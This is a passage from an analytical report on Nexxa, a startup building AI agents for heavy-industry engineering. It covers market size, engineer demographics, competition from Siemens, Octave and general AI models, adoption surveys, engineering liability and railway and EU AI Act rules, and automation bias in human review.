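Faster engineering could still make the available money go further. If engineering makes up 10% of a project's cost and agents reduce that part by a fifth, the whole project becomes 2% cheaper. Across the $9.1 trillion, that would save about $183 billion and close around 5% of the gap. The 10% and one-fifth figures are assumptions, and avoiding delays on site might save more.

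ASCE's estimate also assumes that Congress keeps funding infrastructure at recent levels. If funding returned to its earlier level, the gap would grow to at least $4.4 trillion. Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, reported that the deadline for extending federal surface transport programmes had moved to 11 December 2026, but that, according to a lawyer, not all of the funding had been extended to that date. If the gap widened because Congress spent less, Nexxa's customers would have fewer projects, and demand for its agents would probably fall.

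Nexxa says Europe will need about €12 trillion by 2040, or €800 billion a year, but does not name a source. That figure is the total need, so it cannot be compared with the US gap.

### The age and supply of engineers

Untapped Ventures wrote that experienced engineers are retiring faster than employers can replace them. US data do not support this claim for the main engineering occupations. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* for 2024 and the next edition, *Employed people by detailed occupation and age*, for 2025. The last column is calculated from the counts in each age group.

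| Occupation | Year | Median age | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial engineers | 2024 | 40.3 | 22% |
| Mechanical engineers | 2024 | 40.4 | 21% |
| Civil engineers | 2024 | 41.5 | 24% |
| Cost estimators | 2024 | 42.4 | 24% |
| All US workers | 2024 | 42.2 | 23% |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 2025 | 45.5 | 28% |
| Construction and building inspectors | 2025 | 46.1 | 40% |
| Construction supervisors | 2025 | 46.4 | 28% |

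The typical industrial, mechanical or civil engineer is slightly younger than the typical US worker. In all three occupations, people aged 25 to 34 outnumber those aged 55 and over. Among industrial engineers, 87,000 are in the younger group and 58,000 are in the older one.

The retirement argument fits supervisors, inspectors and mechanics better. Nexxa's agents could help some of these people with paperwork and planning, but the agents can't repair machines. The figures for small occupations are uncertain. The median age in one group of drafters rose from 42.1 to 44.4 in a single year, probably because few of them were surveyed.

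Employers will still have to replace many engineers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Engineers*, the occupation will grow from 351,100 jobs in 2024 to 389,600 in 2034, with about 25,200 openings a year. That makes 252,000 openings over the decade but only 38,500 additional jobs, so about 85% of the openings will come from people who retire, change occupation or leave work for other reasons.

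This turnover supports a more modest version of the investors' claim, because a company loses an engineer's undocumented knowledge whether the engineer retires or changes career. The Bureau also projects that demand will grow 11% over the decade, compared with 3% for all occupations. That could make engineers harder to hire, but the Bureau assumes that employers will fill the extra jobs, so its projection is not evidence of a shortage. Individual railways or factories may have much older staff than the national average, and conditions in Europe may differ.

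### The size of the market

Nexxa wrote in its July 2025 release that more than four million industrial engineers worldwide still rely on fragmented software and manual processes, but it gave no source for the number. The total is plausible for industrial engineers in the strict sense, who design and improve production processes, since the roughly 351,000 in the United States would be about 9% of it. However, it can't be a count of Nexxa's potential users, because some industrial engineers work on things like hospital waiting times.

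The engineers who design railways, buildings and machines are mostly civil, mechanical or electrical engineers. If Nexxa meant to include them, its worldwide figure of four million is probably too low. The Bureau's 2024 survey counted about 1.4 million civil, mechanical, electrical and industrial engineers in one country, more than a third of that figure.

Estimates of the market in dollars vary far more. SiliconANGLE, citing Cognitive Market Research, reported that the "heavy industry engineering sector" was worth $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion in 2023 and 2024 and would grow toward $3.2 trillion by 2031. Wehn described the company's target industries to Pulse 2.0 as a "multi-trillion-dollar opportunity". Figures this large cover the output of whole industries. A contractor's revenue from a new railway line pays for steel, machines and construction workers, and very little of it goes to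 software.

A better estimate starts with the possible users. If each of the four million engineers used a product like Nexxa's at an assumed price of $5,000 a year, the sum would be:

*4 million engineers × $5,000 = $20 billion a year*

This is about 1% of SiliconANGLE's figure, even if every engineer becomes a user. The price is reasonable for the United States, where industrial engineers earn a median of $48.63 an hour. At that wage, $5,000 buys about 103 hours of work, so an agent would have to save roughly two hours a week to cover its price. In countries with much lower wages, it would have to save more time or cost less.

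The investors' case allows for a higher price than ordinary software, because if agents take over work that engineers now do, a customer can pay for them out of its wage budget as well as its software budget. The market would be $40 billion at a price of about $10,000, a tenth of the median US industrial engineer's annual pay, and $4 billion at $1,000, which is closer to the price of an ordinary software tool.

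Nexxa would need only 0.5% of a $20 billion market to reach $100 million in annual revenue. With six-figure contracts, that would take about 100 to 1,000 customers, each with its own software and rules. The engineering time each customer requires is therefore likely to limit Nexxa's growth long before the size of the market does.

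## The case that software makers and general AI models will do this work

Even if the market is as attractive as Nexxa's investors believe, other companies may capture it. The makers of engineering software can add agents to their own programs, and they control the file formats, programming interfaces and customer contracts. General AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also getting better at operating ordinary software, which Nexxa has trained its own vision models to do. If software makers add agents and the general models keep improving, a small specialist may have little to add.

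### Agents from the maker of the software

Siemens is the clearest example of a software maker with its own agent. In April, it began selling the Eigen Engineering Agent to users of TIA Portal, the program engineers use to write control software for factory machines (Siemens, 2026). Eigen writes and tests that code, configures devices and builds the screens that machine operators use.

Nexxa's screen-based agents have to find a field in an image of the screen before they can fill it in. Eigen works directly from the data in the customer's TIA Portal project, as Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* explains, so it already has labelled data for each block of code, each operator screen and the links between them.

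In November 2026 Siemens launched a version of Eigen for SIMATIC PCS 7, its control system for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. Engineers begin a PCS 7 project with spreadsheets listing thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, and copy most of the entries into the control system by hand. For each device, Eigen picks a template from the project's library, creates a control diagram from it, names the diagram to match the plant's conventions and fills in settings such as alarm limits. It checks the result against the spreadsheet and flags missing connections before an engineer applies the changes. If the engineer later uploads a revised spreadsheet, Eigen proposes changes only where the data differ.

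Direct access saves time and avoids copying errors. In a hypothetical plant with 2,000 devices and ten settings each, an agent would have 20,000 entries to make. If it needed ten seconds to make and check each one on the screen, the job would take about 56 hours. If it got 99.9% of them right, 20 would still be wrong, and an engineer would have to find them. Software that copies labelled values from one file to another takes minutes and doesn't misread digits. It can still choose the wrong template, though, and Siemens has engineers approve all of Eigen's results.

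Nexxa could match part of this advantage. In June, Siemens gave Eigen the ability to read electrical designs in the XML and AML formats and turn them into devices and connections in TIA Portal (Siemens, 2026). Nexxa's agents could also read these open formats, and TIA Portal has a programming interface for outside software, called Openness. Siemens' commercial advantage may be larger, because it added the feature to Eigen's standard subscription at no extra cost, while Nexxa would have to charge a customer for building the same thing.

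Siemens offers a free trial of Eigen on its website, and customers can add the subscription to software they already use. Wehn's point to TechIntelPro about rivals' large upfront contracts is therefore a weak argument against Eigen.

It is harder to tell how many customers have done so. TIA Portal's more than 600,000 users are only potential customers for Eigen. Over 100 companies in 19 countries took part in pilots before the launch. Siemens reported that paid licences more than tripled between July and October 2026 but did not say how many there were, so the growth may have started from a small base.

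Eigen also covers only part of the work Nexxa wants. It is an agent for automation engineers who use Siemens' software, and the new version requires PCS 7 version 10 or later. It would not help a metalworking company enter quotes into a 20-year-old estimating program from another maker.

### Products on sale, pilots and demonstrations

Other software makers have also announced agents, but many were not yet on sale. In June 2026, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, NVIDIA and more than a dozen engineering-software companies presented agents based on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's blueprint for agents that work on long tasks. At the show, Synopsys demonstrated an agent that simulated and improved the cooling of a graphics chip. NVIDIA said Cadence was "building" its chip-design agent and Dassault Systèmes was "productizing" a platform for design, simulation and manufacturing.

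Most of these agents simulate physical behaviour or design electronics, so they do not compete directly with Nexxa's work on bids, plans and old business programs. Archie, from the startup P-1 AI, comes closer because it gathers a customer's requirements, selects components and produces engineering documents. NVIDIA says it already works with cooling and power systems for data centres.

Octave, which makes software for designing and running industrial facilities, is even closer to Nexxa in its customers and methods. In July it started CoLabs, an 11-week programme in which its staff work with a customer's staff to turn an idea into a working AI tool, using the customer's own data (Octave, 2026). Nexxa's forward-deployed engineers work in much the same way, but Octave has about 7,200 employees and already supplies the customer's software. The first participants were Bechtel and Fluor, two of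 the largest engineering contractors in the United States.

In September, Octave (2026) also announced that it would build AI into its design and construction platform with MAIRE, an Italian engineering group it has worked with for 20 years. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* that by late November MAIRE and Fluor were developing tools for planning, reviewing 3D models and rule-checking piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how a plant's pipes, valves and sensors connect. A few days earlier, Octave (2026) had reported that its pilots cut manual effort by up to 60%. That is the best result from early projects, and it does not show what an ordinary customer could buy.

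Siemens also has unfinished projects. *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026) reported in November that the company was developing agents to schedule production, and that a digital twin, a computer model of the factory, would check each schedule before release.

| Maker | Work done by the agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens (Eigen, TIA Portal) | Control software for machines | On sale since April 2026 |
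| Siemens (Eigen, PCS 7) | Control software for process plants | Launched in November 2026, with BASF among the first testers |
| Siemens | Production schedules | In development, November 2026 |
| Dassault Systèmes | Design, simulation and manufacturing | In preparation as a product, June 2026 |
| Cadence | Chip design | In development, June 2026 |
| Synopsys | Cooling of electronics | Demonstration, June 2026 |
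| Octave, with MAIRE and Fluor | Planning, diagram checks and model reviews | In development, November 2026 |

Nexxa can answer that no single maker supplies everything a customer uses. Wehn described the company's agents to TechIntelPro as a layer that bridges gaps between fragmented systems. MAIRE, for example, has a project with Octave but has also worked with Autodesk and Microsoft on a system that lets engineers search thousands of models and documents in one place. A contractor that needs separate AI projects for different suppliers' software still has to connect them, and those suppliers have little reason to make a competitor's program work better.

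Siemens, however, has started to sell a product for this problem. In June, Siemens (2026) announced Intelligence Center X, which connects a company's data, coordinates AI agents under common rules and records what they do. Nexxa promises something similar for Nitro. Siemens offers its product to owners of large industrial assets even if their control systems come from other makers. One early customer, Axiz, uses it for pricing, and the Brazilian glass manufacturer Vivix has connected its SAP business software with data from its factory equipment. But the product depends on links to a company's data, and Siemens has not described it as operating old programs through their screens. Nexxa's argument about many makers is therefore most convincing for customers whose programs have no usable interface for such links.

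Siemens' examples and Octave's first participants are also mostly large companies. This leaves some room for Wehn's plan to serve mid-sized firms, although Siemens says that Eigen has customers "of all sizes".

### Siemens as customer, partner, former employer and rival

Siemens appears in Nexxa's story in several roles, and the evidence for each is different.

Nexxa named Siemens as a customer when it announced the seed round, but neither company has published what the agents do there or what Siemens pays. Siemens employs around 319,000 people, and a small contract with one department would be enough to make it a customer.

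Siemens' *Nexxa.ai* page lists Nexxa in the "Service" category of the Xcelerator programme, which is for companies that help customers implement, integrate, operate or maintain Siemens products. Siemens does not identify itself there as a user of Nexxa's agents. The listing gives Nexxa a way to meet Siemens' customers, but it is not evidence that any of them have bought anything.

Wehn's career could explain how both relationships began. Wehn led global go-to-market efforts at Siemens, planning how to bring products to customers, according to the biography TechIntelPro published with its interview. Someone in that job would know which managers buy software and how the partner programme works. Nexxa may find it harder to win large customers where its chief executive has no such contacts.

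The rivalry has grown since Nexxa's first funding round. In May 2025 Siemens (2025) announced agents for industrial automation, with an "orchestrator" that assigns tasks to specialised agents. Nexxa launched Nitro, which has a similar design, four months later. Siemens was also planning a marketplace hub where customers could get other companies' agents alongside its own, which would suit Nexxa. Siemens did not mention the hub when it put Eigen on sale in April 2026. In that announcement it cited its €1 billion investment in industrial AI, more than 70 times Nexxa's total funding.

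These roles can coexist for years. Large software companies often list partners whose products overlap with their own, because customers want a choice and the partners fill gaps. For example, Nexxa's agents could move data from a customer's old planning program into TIA Portal, where Eigen would take over. The danger for Nexxa is that Siemens can see which gaps customers will pay to fill and then fill them itself.

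### General models that operate ordinary software

About a year after Wehn described screen-reading as Nexxa's answer to programs without an API, OpenAI was selling a general model that had the same ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model, released in September 2026, that works across websites, desktop programs and a company's internal tools without needing an API. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with pioneering computer use, and Google is competing for the same work.

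The companies also sell applications that put these abilities on an employee's desktop. With Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a user sets a goal and chooses the files and tools, and the model works out the steps. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's Codex application can see, click and type in every program on a Mac while the user does something else. The Windows version lacked this background control at launch. That matters in engineering, where many programs, including TIA Portal, run only on Windows, but the gap is probably temporary.

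Coordination is becoming a standard feature too. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 as a model that checks its own work and directs other agents, which overlaps with Nitro's main function. A company still needs rules that the model cannot override, but it could get some of those elsewhere. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for instance, is an open-source program that controls which files, networks and tools an agent may use.

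General models are also cheap to run compared with the price of a specialist's contract. Anthropic charges by the token, a small piece of text or image data. In a faster mode, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16 per million tokens that the model receives and $80 per million that it produces. Suppose that entering a quotation takes 40 actions on the screen, and that each one requires 10,000 tokens of screenshots and instructions and produces 300 tokens. The cost is then:

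*input: 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 tokens, × $16 per million = $6.40*

*output: 40 × 300 = 12,000 tokens, × $80 per million = $0.96*

*total: $7.36*

A US industrial engineer earns about that much in nine minutes. A Nexxa contract at the hypothetical price of $300,000 a year would pay for roughly 40,000 such quotations. The numbers of actions and tokens are assumptions, and real costs could be several times higher, but even then the screen work alone wouldn't justify Nexxa's price. Nexxa has to charge mainly for fitting the system to the customer, testing it and keeping it running.

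It is unclear how much of that fitting customers will still need. OpenAI promises that businesses can use Astra in their existing workflows "from day one, without extensive preparation or engineering work". But the early uses it lists are optimising computer chips, finding discrepancies in financial statements and making presentations. No general model comes with knowledge of a company's mark-ups, machine rates and customers.

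However, a customer could give a model this knowledge without Nexxa. An experienced estimator could write the rules in plain language, give the model some old quotations and correct its first attempts. If that works well enough, the customer needs only a subscription and a few weeks of the estimator's time. If it doesn't, because the rules are hard to put into words or mistakes are too expensive, Nexxa's engineers remain worth paying for. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this approach will work, which depends as much on customers' patience and skills as on the models.

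Some customers will also refuse to send their drawings to an outside company. Anthropic offers to process data only in the United States for 10% more, which satisfies a rule about location, but the data still leaves the customer's building. Nexxa could install an open model on the customer's own computers, and its job advertisements suggest it is prepared to do so.

More broadly, any company in Nexxa's position can reply that its products improve when the general models they are built on improve. The startup Cognition, for example, added Astra to its coding agent, Devin, on the day the model was released. Silas Alberti, one of Cognition's research executives, reported that Devin's testing improved immediately. In industry, Vivix has similarly built an AI "Virtual Engineer" on Siemens' Intelligence Center X with Anthropic's Claude.

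Nexxa may benefit in the same way. If its system lets it replace one model with another, each new release could improve its agents at little cost. But Nexxa has also trained vision models on individual programs, and a general model that can operate an unfamiliar program without training would make much of that work obsolete. The pricing rules and test cases would keep their value.

The reply also barely addresses profit. Nexxa's rivals and customers get better models on the same day Nexxa does. A model's maker may also compete with the companies that build on it. OpenAI, for example, sells Codex in competition with Cognition's Devin, which uses OpenAI's Astra model. This competition could force Nexxa to lower its prices even if its product improves every year.

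### Parspec, a specialist with a narrower product

Nexxa also competes with other specialists. One of them, Parspec, has chosen the much narrower task of automating quotations for construction products. Its customers include wholesalers that supply building contractors. Parspec began with electrical products, including lighting, an industry in which Nexxa also reports work.

A contractor that needs lights for a building typically sends the distributor a schedule, a table that lists each type of light and its requirements. The distributor's staff search manufacturers' catalogues for products that match, collect prices and assemble the data sheets for the building's designers to approve. Suppose the schedule asks for 120 dimmable ceiling lights that give at least 4,000 lumens (a measure of brightness) and run on 277 volts:

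| Invented product | Brightness | Voltage | Dimmable | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,200 lumens | 277 | Yes | $140 |
| B | 4,100 lumens | 120 | Yes | $95 |
| C | 3,600 lumens | 277 | Yes | $110 |

Product B is the cheapest but needs a different voltage, and product C is too dim. Only product A qualifies, and 120 lights at $140 each cost $16,800. The comparison is easy once the data are in a table, but it is hard to extract reliable data on many thousands of products from catalogues with different layouts, and to update them when a manufacturer changes a model.

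A software company that does this once can sell the result to every distributor. Assuming the catalogue costs $2 million a year to maintain, 20 customers would each have to contribute $100,000 a year, but 200 customers would each contribute only $10,000. Nexxa can spread only the cost of its reusable toolbox across customers. Parspec's approach is therefore more economical if enough customers need the same thing, while Nexxa's can handle work for which no common catalogue exists.

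Born in Silicon Valley's *68 Hours For One Quote* (2026), a podcast episode with Forest Flager of Parspec, credits the company's agents with cutting quoting times from days to seconds and supporting billions of dollars in sales of electrical products. Those billions are the distributors' sales, not Parspec's revenue. The "seconds" are probably the time the software takes to produce a draft, which someone at the distributor still has to check. The podcast's host runs an AI recruitment firm and interviews founders about their success, so the episode is closer to publicity than to an independent test.

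The podcast also puts Parspec's Series A at $31 million, slightly above the top of the range Nexxa is aiming for in 2027. Parspec has expanded into mechanical and plumbing products, which suit its existing method because they also come with catalogues and technical requirements. Flager says AI coding tools have made the company's software development three to five times faster. Nexxa's supporters count on the same tools to make custom work affordable, but the tools also help a rival like Parspec add product types and connect to customers' systems.

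Some distributors could use Parspec to choose the light and Nexxa's agents to enter the order in an old business system that has no API. But data entry is the part of the job that a general model could most easily take over, while Parspec would still have its product catalogue to sell.

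## The case for slow adoption and the question of responsibility

Nexxa's investors and its rivals disagree about who will sell AI agents to heavy industry, but both expect the industry to buy them soon. Some researchers doubt the timing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than the models, and that this slower change will set the pace of AI's effects.

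Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs but clinical trials still take years. A railway has similar delays. An agent might finish the drawings for a track alteration in an hour, but the railway still has to check them, approve them and find a weekend without trains to do the work. If drafting takes four weeks of a 24-week project, an agent that drafts instantly shortens the project by only a sixth.

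Narayanan and Kapoor introduced this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The paper groups AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, which can take decades to spread. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. The first industrial robot was put into use in 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots. Computers spread faster. The share of employed US adults who used one at work rose from about 25% in 1984 to 50% in 1997.

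Computers are probably the closer precedent for Nexxa, since its agents run on equipment that customers already have. But even 13 years is a long time for a startup that wants to raise its next round in 2027.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise the tendency to end the discussion after finding a bottleneck. If the bottleneck is drug testing, they would next ask whether testing could become faster. For Nexxa's customers, the equivalent question is which approvals need an engineer and which survive out of habit. Delay can also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

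### AI use in construction and manufacturing

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25% said yes in the latest results. A year earlier it was 17.3%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau reworded its question in October 2026, but the result was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after, so the new wording probably explains little of the increase.

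Heavy industry is behind in adopting AI. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at roughly 12% in manufacturing and below 10% in construction and in transportation, compared with nearly 40% in information and professional services. These figures come from special questions the Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026, so adoption is probably somewhat higher now.

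Companies that use AI seldom use it in the work Nexxa cares about most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of AI-using businesses apply it to sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common uses. Two-thirds use it only to help with tasks that people still do. These figures suggest that a company might accept an agent for quotations, which are part of selling, sooner than one for planning production. Only about 10% of the businesses sampled responded, though that still yielded about 117,000 responses.

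Surveys of workers give very different results. In the second quarter of 2026, 43.5% of construction workers used generative AI for work, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The figure was 51.4% one quarter earlier, and a drop that large suggests a small sample. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares workers in five large sectors and finds that AI adoption grew fastest in manufacturing.

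| Group in the United States | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 25.0% | Autumn 2026 |
| Businesses with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average to October 2026 |
| Businesses with 100 to 249 employees | 33.5% | Average to October 2026 |
| Businesses with 50 to 99 employees | 27.9% | Average to October 2026 |
| Manufacturers | About 12% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Construction businesses | Under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |
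| Construction workers (generative AI) | 43.5% | Second quarter of 2026 |

Both kinds of survey can be right. The Census Bureau's share of businesses gives a roofing company with five employees the same weight as a contractor with 5,000. A site manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up an e-mail counts as a user in the workers' survey, even if the employer has bought nothing. Nexxa needs the employer to buy, so the lower figures are the better guide to its sales. The higher figures show that many people who would work with its agents already have some experience with AI.

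Adoption rates by company size matter for Wehn's plan to serve mid-sized companies. About a third of businesses with 100 to 249 employees use AI in some form (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), but using AI agents widely is much rarer. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

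That standstill may mean that mid-sized companies have less use for agents, or that suppliers have not yet offered them anything suitable at a price they can pay. Nexxa is betting on the second explanation, but the survey doesn't show which is right.

### The effect on profit

A company that sees no gain from AI has little reason to hurry. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to it and called the effect significant. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity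 by 1.4% over the next three.

Yet 80% of McKinsey's respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Some may be wrong, but an engineer can also save an hour without adding to profit, because the company gains only if it uses that hour to bid for more work, finish a project sooner or spend less on staff. An agent that prepares quotations twice as fast will not earn a metalworking company much if its machines are already fully booked.

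McKinsey's most successful respondents tend to redesign their work around AI instead of adding AI to existing work. This is awkward for Nexxa, whose main selling point is that customers can keep their programs and routines. The survey doesn't prove that redesign causes the higher profits, since well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. But a customer that wants larger gains may have to accept some of the disruption that Nexxa initially promises to avoid.

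### Wehn's answer: deployment in weeks

Wehn agrees with much of the sceptics' diagnosis. In the interview with Pulse 2.0, Wehn described heavy industry as historically slow to adopt new technology because of its complex workflows, safety requirements and reliance on old systems, and said this "has been our biggest challenge." Nexxa responds that its forward-deployed engineers can put a working system into production within weeks.

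Nexxa's approach addresses two of the three causes of slow adoption. Its agents work in the old programs, and its engineers learn the complex workflows. The third cause, safety requirements, remains because a railway has to satisfy the same rules however quickly Nexxa installs its software.

Installation is only one stage of adoption. Suppose a manufacturer takes 26 weeks to choose a supplier and sign a contract, 12 weeks to review the system's security, 26 weeks to install it at one plant, and 40 weeks to extend it to the others, for a total of 104 weeks. If Nexxa reduces the installation to six weeks, the total falls by about a fifth, to 84 weeks. Starting with a small contract could save more time than fast installation, because a plant manager may be able to approve it without asking headquarters.

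Some obstacles may be easier to remove than the general argument suggests. Garcia Luna reports that US businesses with no plans to use AI most often say it does not apply to their operations. Roughly 20% have safety concerns, and a similar share know too little about what AI can do. A working demonstration with the customer's own drawings could persuade companies that think AI is irrelevant or don't know what it can do. It would do less for those worried about safety, which will want to know what the agents may do without approval.

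### Nexxa's statements on autonomy

Nexxa and Siemens have described the agents' independence in quite different ways:

| Statement | Where | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agents carry out workflows autonomously, while "augmenting human intelligence" | Siemens' page on Nexxa | Undated, with an older product name |
| Humans are always in the loop, and the AI does not design or decide autonomously | Wehn's interview with TechIntelPro | August 2025 |
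| Nexxa is working on "artificial superintelligence for heavy industry" | The same interview | August 2025 |
| Customers will move toward "autonomous enterprises" as they replace old software over five to seven years | Nexxa's article on rebuilding the industrial backbone | February 2026 |

The first two statements can describe different tasks. An agent that copies 50 approved values into an estimating program carries out a workflow on its own, but it does not choose the thickness of a steel plate. The Siemens page doesn't mention an engineer's approval, though it is only a paragraph long.

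The "autonomous enterprises" are five to seven years away from February 2026, which means 2031 to 2033, and Nexxa wants customers to keep their operations safe at every step until then. A company can promise human approval today and still expect to need less of it later. If Nexxa expects this, "always" describes its present product and is not a permanent commitment.

Wehn made the remark about superintelligence in the same interview as the promise about humans, so a difference in dates does not explain it. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. Wehn was answering a question about a "moonshot vision", and nothing else Nexxa has published suggests that it is building such a system. If Nexxa did build one, an engineer could still approve the system's work but might no longer be able to judge it.

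The February article also contains a more practical inconsistency. Nexxa writes that industrial tasks involve exceptions, local constraints and judgment calls, and that well-coordinated agents can handle this complexity. An agent that handles judgment calls is making decisions, at least small ones, such as which of two unclear dimensions is more plausible or whether an old quotation is similar enough to use as a model. An engineer who sees only the finished estimate may never notice that the agent made a choice.

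Nexxa and a customer could remove most of this ambiguity by listing in their contract which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval, and who may change the list. Nexxa's rule-based console could then enforce at least part of that list.

### Who is responsible for a drawing

In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who sign and seal plans to take responsibility for them. An engineer may seal a plan only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. Under North Carolina's code, for example, this means the engineer must have the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work both while it is in progress and when it is finished, and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

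The state's licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), applied these rules to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An engineer who uses AI remains completely responsible for the work, however much of it the AI has done. Engineers must verify the input data, keep detailed records of inputs and outputs, and use AI only for kinds of work they already know how to do. They must also be able to reproduce the result without AI.

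The last requirement rules out using an agent to take on unfamiliar work, though it does not mean doing every job twice. A bridge engineer could let an agent draft a familiar type of beam, but not a railway signalling plan that the engineer could not produce alone.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) reaches a similar conclusion in an ethics opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the case it considers, an environmental engineer has to write a report on groundwater pollution and draw up plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer's mentor, who used to check such work, has just retired. The engineer uses AI for both jobs, checking the report's key facts against professional journals but giving the plans only a cursory look. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required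 by local regulations.

NSPE's ethics board did not object to AI drafting itself. It found the engineer's handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not been in responsible charge of them. It accepted the technical review of the report, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out citations. It found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients about AI use unless the contract requires it, but it favoured telling them when AI produces a substantial part of the work.

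According to the NSPE opinion, an engineer who reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not in responsible charge. Wehn's safeguard is to have an engineer approve the agents' output. That may be enough for a quotation, but an engineer who seals a drawing also has to set the constraints at the start and direct the work as it develops, so Nexxa would have to involve the engineer much earlier.

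NSPE's opinion is not law, and the North Carolina guidelines apply in one state. Other states may move in the same direction, since the national council of licensing boards adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in 2025 (NCEES, 2025). NSPE would go further. It argued in a 2023 position statement that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If states adopted that view, Nexxa might need licensed engineers of its own for some projects. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in extending the requirement.

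Many industrial drawings carry no engineer's seal, because many states do not require a licence for engineers who work on their own employer's products. A manufacturer's engineer can then approve an agent's drawing without risking a licence. But the company is still liable to its customers under its contracts and product liability law, and whether it can recover a loss from Nexxa depends mainly on their contract.

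### Railway software and the EU AI Act

Rail has additional rules for software. The European standard EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software for railway control and protection systems and for trains. It sorts the tools that developers use into three classes, according to the harm that a faulty tool could do:

| Class | What the tool does | Possible task for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute to the software that runs on the railway | Formatting a project report |
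| T2 | It supports testing or checking, so a fault could leave an error undiscovered | Comparing test results with requirements |
| T3 | Its output contributes, directly or indirectly, to the running software or its data | Preparing data for a signalling system |

A tool's class depends on how it is used, so the same Nexxa agent could belong to any of the three. A T1 tool needs little justification. For T2 and T3, the developers have to explain why they chose the tool, identify how it could fail, and plan how to prevent or catch those failures. For T3, they also need evidence that the output is correct or that they would detect a fault.

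That evidence is hard to provide for an agent whose answers can vary. Developers can test a conventional program that converts a track plan into signalling data, then use the same version for years. They would probably have to check every output from an agent by hand or with a separate tool. Nexxa would find it much easier to start with a railway supplier's quotations, which the standard does not cover.

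The EU's AI Act is less of an obstacle than its reputation suggests. It reserves its strictest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components used in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include safety components of products, such as machines, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law.

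An agent that prepares a quotation, reconciles two spreadsheets or helps draft a drawing does not normally fit either description, because it helps someone design or sell a product but is not part of it. An agent that controlled a safety function in an electricity grid could qualify. For railway products, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the EU's railway legislation.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. EU institutions then moved to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of Nexxa's present work would fall outside the duties on either timetable. The "autonomous enterprises" of the early 2030s might be covered if agents by then run equipment as well as prepare documents.

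### How well people catch a machine's errors

All these rules rely on a person to notice when the system is wrong. Experiments in medicine give reason for caution. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. The radiologists had help from a supposed AI system whose suggestions the researchers controlled. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

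| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience still helped a good deal, so losing senior engineers could weaken human review at companies that hope agents will replace some of those engineers' knowledge.

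Engineers may do better than these radiologists, because rating an X-ray takes judgement, while an engineer can compare a thickness on a form directly with the number on the drawing. They may also do worse, because errors would be much rarer in a good engineering system than in the main part of the experiment, where almost a third of the suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct estimates in a row may not look closely at the next one.

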